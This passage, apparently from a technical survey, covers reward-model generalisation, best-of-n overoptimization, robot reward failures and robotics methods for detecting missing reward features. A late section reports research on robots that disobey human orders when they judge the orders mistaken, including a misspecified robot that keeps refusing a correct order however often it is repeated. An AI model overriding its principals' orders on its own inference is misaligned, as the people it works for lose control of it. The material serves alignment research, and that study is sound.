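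Krack and colleagues blame much of the drop on the simulator, whose reward for closing the drawer is mostly binary. During random movements the true reward is almost always zero, while the model's predictions vary. This can't be the whole explanation, because the accuracy measure leaves out pairs with nearly equal true rewards, so two moments that both deserve zero should not have counted against the model. The model did much better on runs by an expert policy, where Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. The fall to chance probably understates what the model had learned about closing drawers, and it comes from a single task.

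Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, ran a broader test with agents that act through text. They used five environments: household chores, school science experiments, adventure games, online shopping and stacking blocks. In each, they fine-tuned a small language model to predict how far an agent had got toward its goal, then tested it on the other four. Their error measure is

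error = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the predicted and true rewards along a run. It is 0 for perfect correlation, 0.71 for none and 1 for a perfectly reversed prediction.

| Environment used for training | Error in that environment | Average error in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Science experiments | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Online shopping | 0.24 | 0.69 |
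| Stacking blocks | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Adventure games | 0.20 | 0.62 |

Shen and colleagues report an average increase of 138%. A naive baseline that assumes steady progress had an error of 0.54 across the five environments, and the trained models did no better outside the environments they were trained on. The shopping model had an error of 0.71 on chores, blocks and adventure games, which means its scores were almost unrelated to progress.

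These results concern new categories, since shopping and stacking blocks share almost no objects or actions. The network was large enough for all five environments, since its overall error was 0.28 when the researchers trained it on all of them.

### New preferences

A reward model trained on many people's choices tends to learn what most of them liked. If most raters preferred detailed answers, a model that doesn't account for the current user's preferences will still score a detailed answer highly when that user wants a terse one.

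*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to preferences stated or implied in the prompt. Zhou and Li took existing prompts on chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four answers to each in clearly different styles, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model given all four answers then wrote a new prompt for each, designed so that only that answer would fit and the other three would be wrong. For a question about the meaning of armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four answers and their matching prompts, with two paraphrases of each prompt.

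The best of 24 reward models, an 8-billion-parameter model called Skywork-Reward-V2, picked the better of two answers 69.97% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A harder test is to rank the right answer above all three others, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The best score on this test was 49.27%, from a general language model with 235 billion parameters that the researchers prompted to rank the answers. Skywork scored 49.16%. If Skywork's three comparisons were independent, it would get all of them right only 34% of the time (0.70 cubed), so its errors must cluster in particular cases.

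The two models differed much more in stability. Skywork ranked the four answers identically for all three wordings of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the larger model. One small language model that rated each answer separately had a pairwise accuracy of 44%, below chance, probably because it often gave two answers the same rating, which the benchmark counts as an error.

The benchmark contains mostly harder cases, not new categories of preference, although its name stands for generalization across preferences. Every preference combines five familiar qualities of style, and the prompt provides the evidence for which combination is right. Zhou and Li acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't represent users who care about something else, such as cultural context. Language models also generated the prompts and answers, so real users might produce different rankings.

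### Behaviour that the reward itself selects

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling: generate n responses and keep the one with the highest reward. Suppose that 1% of responses are of a kind that the reward model wrongly scores above all others. They might cite impressive sources that don't exist, for example. The chance that at least one of n responses is of this kind, and therefore wins, is

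1 − 0.99ⁿ

For n = 100, this is 1 − 0.366, or about 63%.

An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect the problem. Suppose 1% of responses have a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all the others. Exactly one of two random responses is flawed in 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, of pairs. If the model ranked everything else perfectly, its pairwise accuracy would be at least 98%, but it would still pick a flawed response most of the time when choosing from 100.

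More selection can also make the results worse after first making them better. Suppose the true quality of normal responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that the reward model ranks these correctly, and that every flawed response has a quality of −3:

| Responses to choose from | Chance of selecting a flawed one | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 |
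| 4 | 4% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.10 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.98 |

The average reward goes up in every row, so a developer watching only the reward would see steady improvement. Scores that the reward model gives outside its competence therefore look excellent.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern, called overoptimization, in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, who would have been too expensive, and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its choices. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold reward first rose with the square root of the policy's distance from its starting point, then stalled or fell. This distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the old ones. For best-of-n sampling, it is usually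 taken to be ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for n = 100.

Later work has generalised the finding. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites a result that an initial improvement followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n. The result presumably holds only if the reward model has certain kinds of error, since removing the flawed 1% from the example above would also remove the decline.

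Gao and his colleagues found no clean rule for how much the amount of preference data helps. Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their theory, every possible response has an independent true reward, normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. A policy can therefore do no better than choosing the best of roughly 2pM relevant responses. The distance K that the policy is allowed to move sets a second limit, and the lower of the two applies:

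gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

With σ = 1, p = 1% and 10,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to about 3.3. A million comparisons raise the limit only to about 4.4. Under this formula, once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), which is 5.3 in the smaller case, optimizing further can't raise the limit and may lead to overoptimization.

They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and looked for the n at which the gold reward peaked. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, so the evidence for very slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

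The experiment provides less evidence about truly new behaviour, because its test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts and best-of-n can only select responses that the original policy already writes occasionally. A policy trained against the reward can learn to write responses that the original would almost never produce. Aouad and colleagues leave such training, and the use of human preferences, to future work.

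### High scores for failed robot attempts

A related problem arises in robotics, where training datasets consist mostly of successes. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), which argues for collecting more "bad" robot data, tested three recent reward models on videos of real robots. The first was trained on successful runs and artificially altered versions of them. The second was OpenAI's GPT-5, instructed to judge the video frame by frame, and the third was a vision-language model fine-tuned to estimate progress. Human evaluators had scored every run from 0 to 100, and the paper checked whether the reward models ranked pairs of runs in the same order as the evaluators' scores did.

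The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs when the robot picked up and placed objects. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s when it poured something or turned an object around, and to between 52% and 62% when it used a tool. In one video, a robot pouring nuts from a cup spilled some outside the plate, but two of the models kept raising their scores. In another, a robot lifting a lid with two hands knocked it into a bowl despite instructions to avoid this, and all three models still gave high rewards.

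The decline from placing objects to using tools comes mainly from harder cases. People judge tool use by small details of execution, and the test does not establish that the tasks were new to the models. The high scores for failures are closer to what a missing category would produce. A model that has seen mostly successful runs can learn that a hand approaching a lid means progress without learning how much a collision should lower the reward. Part of the disagreement could also come from how the researchers computed the totals. They added up the reward at every step, so a run could get a higher total just by lasting longer.

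The models lack information about force and touch, but Tian and colleagues point out that the human evaluators had none either. They also argue that measuring a model's uncertainty, for instance with an ensemble, is not an easy substitute for changing the data, because it is extremely hard to estimate how often a model will approve a failure if the data contain only successes. Detectors trained only on known classes face much the same problem.

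### Training on failures

Tian and colleagues tried adding information about typical failures to GPT-5's instructions. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of the failures raised GPT-5's agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as placing and pushing objects, but not on tool use. Adding a score for every moment of the failed run raised agreement by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

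However, the examples came from the same tasks as the test, and the researchers selected the moment-by-moment scores by checking them against human preferences within those tasks. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use examples of the failures it is about to judge, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of failure.

In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected failures on a much larger scale. Their dataset contains 124,354 simulated robot runs on 85 tasks, and 85,969 of the runs failed. They drew up a list of 36 types of failure, such as losing hold of an object, and revised it during collection when they found failures it didn't cover. They then trained a reward model on 23,608 of the runs, about 70% of them failures, to predict progress, success and the type of failure.

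On new runs of the same 50 tasks, the new model told success from failure with an AUROC of 0.995, while four publicly released reward models scored between 0.52 and 0.75. The comparison is slightly unfair because only the new model had trained on these tasks in this simulator, but it shows how badly general-purpose reward models can do in an unfamiliar setting.

A smaller experiment in the paper is more informative about new tasks. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on only ten of the tasks and tested it on all 50, and the AUROC was still 0.975. The average error in estimated progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.12 on the ten familiar tasks and 0.18 on all 50, which implies about 0.19 on the other 40. The best of the four public models had an error of 0.25. Much of what the model learned from failures therefore transferred to new tasks, at least when the simulator and the policy making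 the mistakes stayed the same.

Training a policy against the reward tested the reward model further, because training changes the behaviour that the model has to score. On five tasks, the starting policy succeeded 38.0% of the time. Training with the simulator's own success signal raised this to 40.8%, and training with the new reward, including penalties for predicted failures, raised it to 50.6%. A learned reward can beat a true success signal because it provides feedback throughout each attempt, not only at the end. The result suggests that the reward model kept working as the policy's behaviour changed, though the tasks were familiar and longer training might have exposed errors that this run didn't.

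There is less evidence from real robots in new places. *Robometer* (2026) introduces a reward model trained on comparisons between runs, and tests how well it detects failures in 100 real runs, 70 of which failed. The runs covered seven tasks in scenes absent from the model's training data. The model did better than a rival, particularly on subtle failures in folding a towel or pulling out a tissue. But it was also one of the four public models in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, where its AUROC was 0.75, so success in one new setting evidently doesn't guarantee success in another.

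### Searching for the reward model's errors

Developers of language models can generate failures much more easily than roboticists can. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model to find its own mistakes. They look for good responses with low scores and bad responses with high scores.

To find a good response with a low score, they start with a policy that normally writes good responses. At each step, they choose among the policy's most likely next words or word fragments to lower the reward, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent. The finished response should still be good, because every piece of it was among the policy's most likely choices. To find a bad response with a high score, they use a policy trained to prefer bad responses and steer it toward higher rewards.

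They ran the search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model had fitted best, which their earlier work suggested have the most influence on what it learns. When the model wrongly ranked a new response against the other response in the original pair, they added the corrected pair to the data. This increased one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. They then trained a new reward model from scratch.

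To test the result, they altered responses in four ways: padding them out, capitalizing harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. The new reward models lost less accuracy than the old ones on average, although they did slightly worse with capitals. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine pairs and may be due to chance.

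The search didn't target any of those four alterations specifically, so the improvement extends somewhat beyond the errors used in retraining. But all four change the surface of a response to a familiar kind of prompt, and none introduces a new task or a new kind of harm. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that the method makes a reward model robust in general, and they note that nobody could generate every possible failure as text. Their search also relies on the two policies to supply the right answers. If neither policy handles a kind of response well, there is no reason to trust the label it receives.

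*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes another version of the idea, in which an attack looks for responses that one reward model scores above an ordinary response but for which an uncertainty measure, computed from two reward models, is very high. The researchers label these responses as worse than the ordinary ones, add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and train a new reward model. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

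That test uses the same attack, so a different one might still succeed. The labels may also be wrong, because the method assumes that a response far from the training data is probably bad. This is reasonable for gibberish with a high score, but a policy might also produce an unusual response that is better than anything the raters saw. The method would then train the reward model to reject it.

### Structured state descriptions

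Shen and colleagues propose to avoid fitting a reward model. Their system, StateFactory, uses a language model to turn the goal and each observation into lists of objects with attributes, then measures how similar each observation's list is to the goal's. If the goal is to put a hot mug in the cabinet, the goal's list contains a mug with the temperature "hot" and the location "in the cabinet".

For each object in the goal, the system finds the best match in the current state. It scores each match by multiplying the similarity of the two names by the average similarity of their attributes. The reward is the average of the best scores over all objects in the goal. Suppose the goal is a hot mug in the cabinet, but the mug is cold and on the table. A text-embedding model gives a similarity of 0.2 for "cold" and "hot" and 0.4 for "on the table" and "in the cabinet", so the reward is (0.2 + 0.4)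 / 2 = 0.3. Heating the mug raises the reward to (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7, and then putting the mug in the cabinet raises the reward to 1.

With no training on any of the five environments, the system had an overall error of 0.297, close to the 0.282 of the model trained on all five and far lower than the errors of single-environment models on environments they weren't trained on. The error depended heavily on the level of detail used to compare the goal with the current state. It was 0.57 with raw observations, 0.43 with a text summary of the state, and 0.35 with a list of objects that didn't separate their attributes.

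However, much of StateFactory's advantage over the trained reward models comes from using a larger language model. When Shen and colleagues asked the same language model to rate progress directly, the error was 0.322. This direct method had a lower error than StateFactory at stacking blocks (0.363 against 0.427) and at adventure games (0.115 against 0.201), but a higher error in the other three environments.

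An agent that used the rewards to rank its candidate actions completed 56% of household chores, up from 34%, and 35% of science tasks, up from 23%. Choosing among a few candidates gives an agent little chance to exploit errors in the reward, though, and the researchers didn't train a policy to maximize it. The environments are all public, so the language model may have encountered them before. They are also all text-based, so the experiments don't show whether the method would work with a robot's camera images.

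StateFactory can handle a new goal because the goal supplies the list of things to check. Anything not included in the goal doesn't affect the reward. If a robot knocks a glass off the shelf while putting the hot mug in the cabinet, it still receives a reward of 1.

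## Detecting and adding what a reward model leaves out

The broken glass in the last example didn't affect the reward because the goal didn't include it. If the owner grabs the robot's arm to save the next glass, the robot has evidence that its reward is incomplete. With most reward-learning methods, the robot misinterprets this evidence because it treats every correction as a reason to prefer one listed reward function to another.

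### A "none of these" hypothesis

Suppose a robot carrying a cup considers two reward functions. In one, the person wants the cup close to the table, and in the other, the person wants it away from the laptop. The person then twists the robot's wrist. This correction has a probability of 0.002 under the first hypothesis and 0.0001 under the second. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives the first hypothesis a probability of

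0.002 / (0.002 + 0.0001) ≈ 95%

As in the earlier example with two wrong hypotheses, the robot becomes confident in one hypothesis even though neither predicted the correction. A robot that asks for help only when it can't decide between its hypotheses would therefore lower the cup without asking.

The designer can add a third hypothesis, "none of these", with a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.05:

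| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the table | 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.0009 | 15% |
| Away from the laptop | 0.45 | 0.0001 | 0.000045 | 1% |
| None of these | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 84% |

The 84% depends heavily on the likelihood of 0.05. With 0.001 instead, "none of these" would end up at about 10%. Someone has to choose this likelihood, because "none of these" makes no predictions of its own. The probabilities of all possible corrections must add up to one, so if this correction gets 0.05, at most 19 others can get as much. If the robot distinguishes 1,000 corrections and treats them all as equally likely when no listed preference applies, each gets 0.001.

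The designer can assume a distribution for unexplained corrections or collect examples of people correcting things the robot doesn't model. The best-known method in robotics does both.

### Situational confidence

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for physical corrections, and Bobu and colleagues extended it to demonstrations in 2020. It starts from the usual assumption that people are noisily rational. A number β sets how strongly they favour better paths. If one path has one more unit of reward than another, the person is e^β times as likely to choose it, which is about 2.7 times for β = 1 and 22,000 times for β = 10. When β is zero, the person chooses at random.

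Researchers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and her colleagues instead infer it together with the reward weights θ, and call it situational confidence. If some set of weights explains what the person did, those weights get a high probability along with a high β. If no weights explain it, the most probable value of β is low for all of them. At β = 0, every path is equally likely whatever the weights, so the robot learns nothing about the weights from the input. Low values of β therefore do the job of "none of these", with a likelihood spread evenly over the possible paths. For demonstrations, the 2020 version approximates those paths with a sample of 1,500. (Doubling θ and halving β would leave every prediction unchanged, so the method fixes the length of θ at one.)

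Researchers tested this by having 12 people guide a robot arm as it moved a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When people were asked to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no feature measured, the robot's belief spread over all the possible weights, at the lowest values of β.

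### The estimate for corrections

Corrections are harder because the robot has to respond while it is moving, and joint inference over β and θ is too slow. The researchers therefore estimate β first, from how efficiently the person pushed. Write u for the push, as a list of k torques, one for each joint, and ‖u‖² for the sum of their squares. Write u* for the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The 2018 estimate is

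β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Suppose a push has only two components, down and sideways, and the robot's only feature is height above the table. The smallest push with the same effect on height has the same downward component and no sideways one, so the difference in the denominator is the sideways component squared. A sideways component of 0.2 gives β̂ = 2 / (2 × 0.04) = 25, while a sideways component of 2 gives β̂ = 0.25. Someone who only wanted the cup lower would be unlikely to push that hard sideways, so a low β̂ suggests that they wanted something else.

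The robot then updates its weights. Here θ contains weights on costs, so a larger weight on distance to the table keeps the arm lower. The robot extends the push into a full corrected path and compares its feature totals, Φ, with those of the planned path. The standard update is

new θ = θ − α(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

where α is the learning rate. If the push reduces the total distance to the table by 5 and α is 0.1, the weight on that distance rises by 0.5. The new method multiplies the change by w, the probability that the listed features explain the push:

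new θ = θ − α × w × (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

With w = 0.1, the weight rises by only 0.05. With w = 0, it doesn't change at all. (Since w depends on the new weights, the robot solves this equation numerically.)

To calculate w, the robot compares two explanations of the push, so it needs a likelihood for the "unexplained" one. To estimate this, the researchers asked another 12 people to correct particular features, then computed β̂ both with the relevant feature on the robot's list and with it removed, which showed what values of β̂ to expect in each case. They also assumed that unexplained pushes produce feature totals normally distributed around those of the planned path. If that distribution is much too wide or much too narrow, the likelihood of an unexplained push falls to almost nothing, and the robot learns from every push. The researchers had no automatic way to set the width.

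### Keeping the cup upright

In one of the 2020 examples, the robot models only distance to the table, and a person keeps turning its cup upright, which also changes the height of the arm. The standard method treats this change as a preference about height, so the weight on distance to the table keeps changing and the arm starts to oscillate. The new method estimates a low β̂ each time and barely changes the weight, but the robot still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright.

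A user study with 12 new participants compared the two methods on a real robot arm. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other. The researchers measured error as the difference between the feature totals of the robot's path and those of the path they had asked people to teach. The new method had significantly lower error when the feature was missing (p = 0.001). There was no significant difference when the robot had the feature, though a study this small could easily miss a slight increase in error with the new method.

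Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which is expected because the method mainly prevents unwanted changes.

### When a listed feature explains too much

A missing feature does not always lower the robot's confidence. When people started their demonstrations from a different position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot became highly confident that people cared about the laptop. Only the paths that clearly ignored the laptop revealed that a feature was missing.

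Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem for large hypothesis spaces. The more reward functions a robot can represent, the more likely it is that one of them fits any single input, so a missing feature looks like slight noise. In the extreme case, the robot in the two-component push example would also have a feature for sideways position. No other push could then produce the same change in both features, so every push would look perfectly efficient, even one meant for something else. The researchers compute β̂ separately for each feature, which avoids this extreme, but a longer list of features still makes an accidental match more likely. They propose gathering more input from more varied situations, since a wrong explanation that fits one demonstration is unlikely to fit all of them.

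The method can't distinguish a missing feature from a bad model of how people behave, so it can also treat a feature as missing when it is on the list. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, the best path under the robot's feature was to drop straight to the table and then move along it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked poorly explained even though the robot had the right feature, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify it.

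### Teaching a missing feature

Reducing the update is a stopgap, because the reward still leaves out the person's preference. One option is to ask for complete demonstrations and fit a neural network that computes the reward directly from the positions of everything in the scene. Such a network can represent the missing preference, but many rewards fit a few demonstrations, and most of them are wrong in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

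In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the robot stops updating its weights when β̂ falls below a threshold and asks the person for a different kind of data, called feature traces. In a feature trace, the person moves the robot's arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person holds the arm over the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in several directions.

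One trace gives many comparisons, because every earlier state should have a higher feature value than every later one. A trace of 39 states, about the average in the experiments, gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, so ten traces give 7,410. The method also adds 90 pairs in which the two values should be equal, because all the traces should start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. A small neural network then learns the feature from these pairs, using the Bradley-Terry model with feature values in place of rewards.

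The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then returns to the correction it couldn't explain and applies the standard update, which can now adjust the new feature's weight. Finally, it plans a new path.

The researchers themselves first taught the robot six features, including distance to a laptop and whether a cup was upright. On 10,000 test positions, many far from the traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the intended ones. The hardest feature was a penalty for touching two objects, with a smaller penalty for passing between them, and the robot learned only its general shape.

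They then compared the method with a network that learned the reward from demonstrations. In three tasks, each with one missing feature, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data, although the demonstrations contained more states. Paths planned with those rewards also scored better under the true reward.

Twelve people new to the method taught three features in a simulator because the pandemic prevented a study with the real robot arm. Their features were much closer to the researchers' own than to an untrained network's. Rewards built from these imperfect features still beat the network trained on expert demonstrations from the real arm.

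The results are encouraging, but the researchers simplified the task in ways that limit what the results show about unknown preferences. They told participants which feature to teach, so the study didn't test whether people can work out what the robot is missing. All the participants had technical backgrounds. The experiments also focused mainly on learning a feature already known to be missing, and they give little indication of how often the threshold would trigger unnecessary lessons.

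The new feature also depends on what the robot can measure. The network could use only the positions of joints and objects and the orientation of the hand, so it could not learn that a cup is fragile or hot, however many traces it received. When it was given positions and orientation together, it picked up accidental correlations, so the researchers used only positions for some features and only orientation for the others. This meant someone had to know roughly what kind of feature was missing.

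### Listed but poorly taught

A reward can also be wrong about a feature that the robot already has. In the earlier coffee example, distance to the laptop was one of the robot's features, but the person was too busy keeping the cup upright to demonstrate it consistently. Situational confidence would probably stay high, because a reward based only on the cup's angle explains the demonstrations quite well.

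Merker and colleagues look for this problem by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If a person is attending to a feature, its values should be similar every time. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers simulate a demonstrator for each possible combination of attended features and record how much each feature varies with and without attention. With four features there are 16 combinations, and the robot picks the one that best matches the real demonstrations. Features that are probably irrelevant to the task also vary a lot, so a language model removes them.

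If a feature varies a lot across demonstrations, the person may be indifferent to it or may just have been distracted. The robot therefore says which feature it is uncertain about, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. When it refits the reward, it relies on the first demonstrations mainly for the features people attended to without prompting, and on the new ones mainly for the feature it named.

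In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the researchers compared this explanation with two alternatives: asking for more demonstrations without giving a reason, and first showing what the robot would currently do. On a scale covering the full range of rewards in the test set, the explanation improved the result by 0.021, while the alternatives reduced it by 0.018 and 0.016. These changes are small, and much of the difference came from the refitting. When the researchers gave all three conditions the same special weighting, the differences were no longer significant. That weighting is justified only if it is known what people were attending to, and the explanation gives grounds for assuming this. People who only watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had not learned correctly.

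The explanations did not significantly reduce workload, and participants were split over which condition they preferred. The explanations always named the right feature, so the study tested how people respond to a correct diagnosis but did not measure how often the robot would make one.

*Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons, in which the robot shows two paths and the person picks one. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, starts from scratch on the poorly taught ones and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Ordinarily, it would start from everything it inferred from the demonstrations and waste its first questions correcting its mistakes about the poorly taught features. For each question, the robot chooses the pair of paths whose comparison should reduce its remaining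 uncertainty the most. This pair tends to differ in the poorly taught features.

In simulation, this method recovered 13.0% more reward than the standard one after five questions and 11.3% more after ten, averaged over 20 settings. The largest advantage in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, both the new starting point and an explanation of what to focus on significantly improved the learned reward. Participants also found the questions easier to answer when they had an explanation.

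However, when people compare two paths on only one feature, such as distance from a person, their answers don't show how much that feature matters relative to others, such as keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the results with explanations improved over the first few questions and then got worse. If the robot wrongly flags a feature as poorly taught, it also discards what it had correctly learned about that feature. The human study avoided this problem by giving the robot the true list of poorly taught features.

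Neither method can identify a missing feature, because a robot can't measure variation in something it doesn't compute. The robot might even ask for demonstrations about the wrong feature. Suppose someone keeps a cup away from a cat, but none of the robot's features measures distance to the cat. Avoiding the cat may make the cup's distance to a laptop vary widely, and the robot would then ask for more demonstrations about the laptop.

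### Options the person never considered

A robot with a complete list of features can still infer the wrong preferences. It must also assume what else the person could have done, because a choice is informative only when compared with the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy package because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts.

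The error comes from the choice model, a softmax over the options with each reward multiplied by β. Its denominator sums over everything the person could have chosen. Suppose β is 1 and the robot considers two kinds of shopper. One values the flashy pack at 2 and the cheap pack at 0, and the other values the flashy pack at 0 and the cheap pack at 2. If both packs are options, these shoppers buy the flashy one with probabilities of 88% and 12%, so a robot with equal priors that sees a flashy purchase becomes 88% sure that it has met the first kind. If the flashy pack is the only option, both shoppers always buy it, and the robot should learn nothing from the purchase about which kind it has met.

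Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes on small grids where a robot must reach a goal and avoid lava. They measured regret, which is how much less true reward the robot earns than a robot that knows the person's real options. The worst results, with a mean regret of 2.059, came when the robot wrongly believed the person could take the best path and also overlooked options the person did have. Mean regret was 0.228 and −0.001 in the two most similar conditions. Most runs were harmless, but a few had very high regret.

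In one such failure, the person had to choose between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot imagined only alternatives that were shorter and had even less lava, so it wrongly concluded that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible.

The paper also proves that assuming the wrong set of options can result in zero expected regret. This holds if the person would choose the same thing from the real set and the imagined one, and if swapping the two sets would give an equally likely mistake. Each harmful mix-up is then offset by its reverse, which helps. The theorem averages over many random mistakes, so it offers little reassurance about a particular robot whose designers always make the same one. A more realistic test, in which people considered only paths that ended at the goal, produced a regret of 0.666.

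Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest assuming that a person had too many options rather than too few. The options are known when someone compares two paths or two responses, which removes most of the problem, but they aren't known when someone physically corrects a robot. The estimate β̂ is based on the assumption that the person could have made the smaller push u*, but someone who can't reach the top of the arm may have to push at an angle. The push would then look inefficient, and the robot might wrongly infer that a feature was missing.

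### Obedience with the wrong preferences

A robot that acts on an inferred reward may also disobey a direct order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step, estimates the person's reward weights from the orders so far, and takes the action that is best under that estimate.

If the robot's model is right, there is a good case for letting it disobey some orders. People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, and the paper proves that a robot acting on its average belief about the weights can expect to do at least as well as one that always obeys. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying, and always obeying is optimal only if the person never makes mistakes.

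The argument fails when the set of possible preferences is wrong. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot follows an order only if the ordered action is best under at least one preference it can represent. Suppose there are two features and three actions, with feature values of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). However the robot weights the features, the middle action is never better than both of the others. If the middle action is the only one that spares the cat, and the robot has no feature for cats, the robot will treat every order to take that action as a mistake, however often the person repeats it.

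This happens all the time when there are very few features. A robot with ten actions and one feature can only prefer the action with the highest or lowest value of that feature, so it would refuse the other eight.

The paper's results on the effects of missing or extra features come from simulations, not proofs. Robots that lacked some relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right list, but still eventually gained the full benefit of acting on their own estimates. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

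They also propose a test for missing features, based on the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the set of feature weights that makes the person's orders most probable. After a single order, a robot using this estimate will obey if any weights could make the order the best action. They prove this for noisily rational people, with a generous limit on the size of the weights. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, but checks whether it would have followed each one if that order were its only evidence. If it would have refused more than a small share, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it continues to obey. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

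The test works best when the robot's list of features is very short. With ten actions and nine features, each action is best under some set of weights unless the feature values happen to be linearly related. The robot would then pass the test whether it lacked one important feature or a hundred. Adding features makes a robot more likely to follow orders, but it also lets the robot explain almost any order, which removes the evidence that a feature is missing.

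## Acting when the learned reward may not apply

A robot may have to act before anyone teaches it a missing feature, or even notices that one is missing. It then needs to identify which parts of its reward it can rely on. It can use the conditions in which the designer tested the reward as evidence, because the reward's scores don't indicate where it is reliable.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot later comes across lava. The reward doesn't penalise lava, but that doesn't mean she wanted the robot to drive through it. A reward with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on every map she tested, so her tests couldn't reveal the omission.

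Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment, as measured by the intended reward:

P(written reward | w) ∝ e^(β w·φ)

Here w is the list of weights in the intended reward, φ is the list of average feature totals for the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and w·φ is the resulting total reward. β measures how skilled the robot assumes the designer is, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

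Suppose that a training map offers a path across three grass cells and a path over dirt that costs one extra step. The designer can write a reward that leads to either path, and she writes the one that avoids grass. With β = 1 and four equally likely intentions, Bayes' rule gives:

| Intended reward per cell | Total for dirt path | Total for grass path | Chance of writing the grass-avoiding reward | Posterior |
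|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −1, lava 0 | −1 | −3 | 88% | 38% |
| Grass −1, lava −10 | −1 | −3 | 88% | 38% |
| Grass 0, lava 0 | −1 | 0 | 27% | 12% |
| Grass 0, lava −10 | −1 | 0 | 27% | 12% |

The robot now estimates a 77% chance that the designer dislikes grass, but its estimate for lava is still 50%. No training path contained lava, so every lava weight was multiplied by zero. The robot's estimate for lava therefore comes entirely from its prior.

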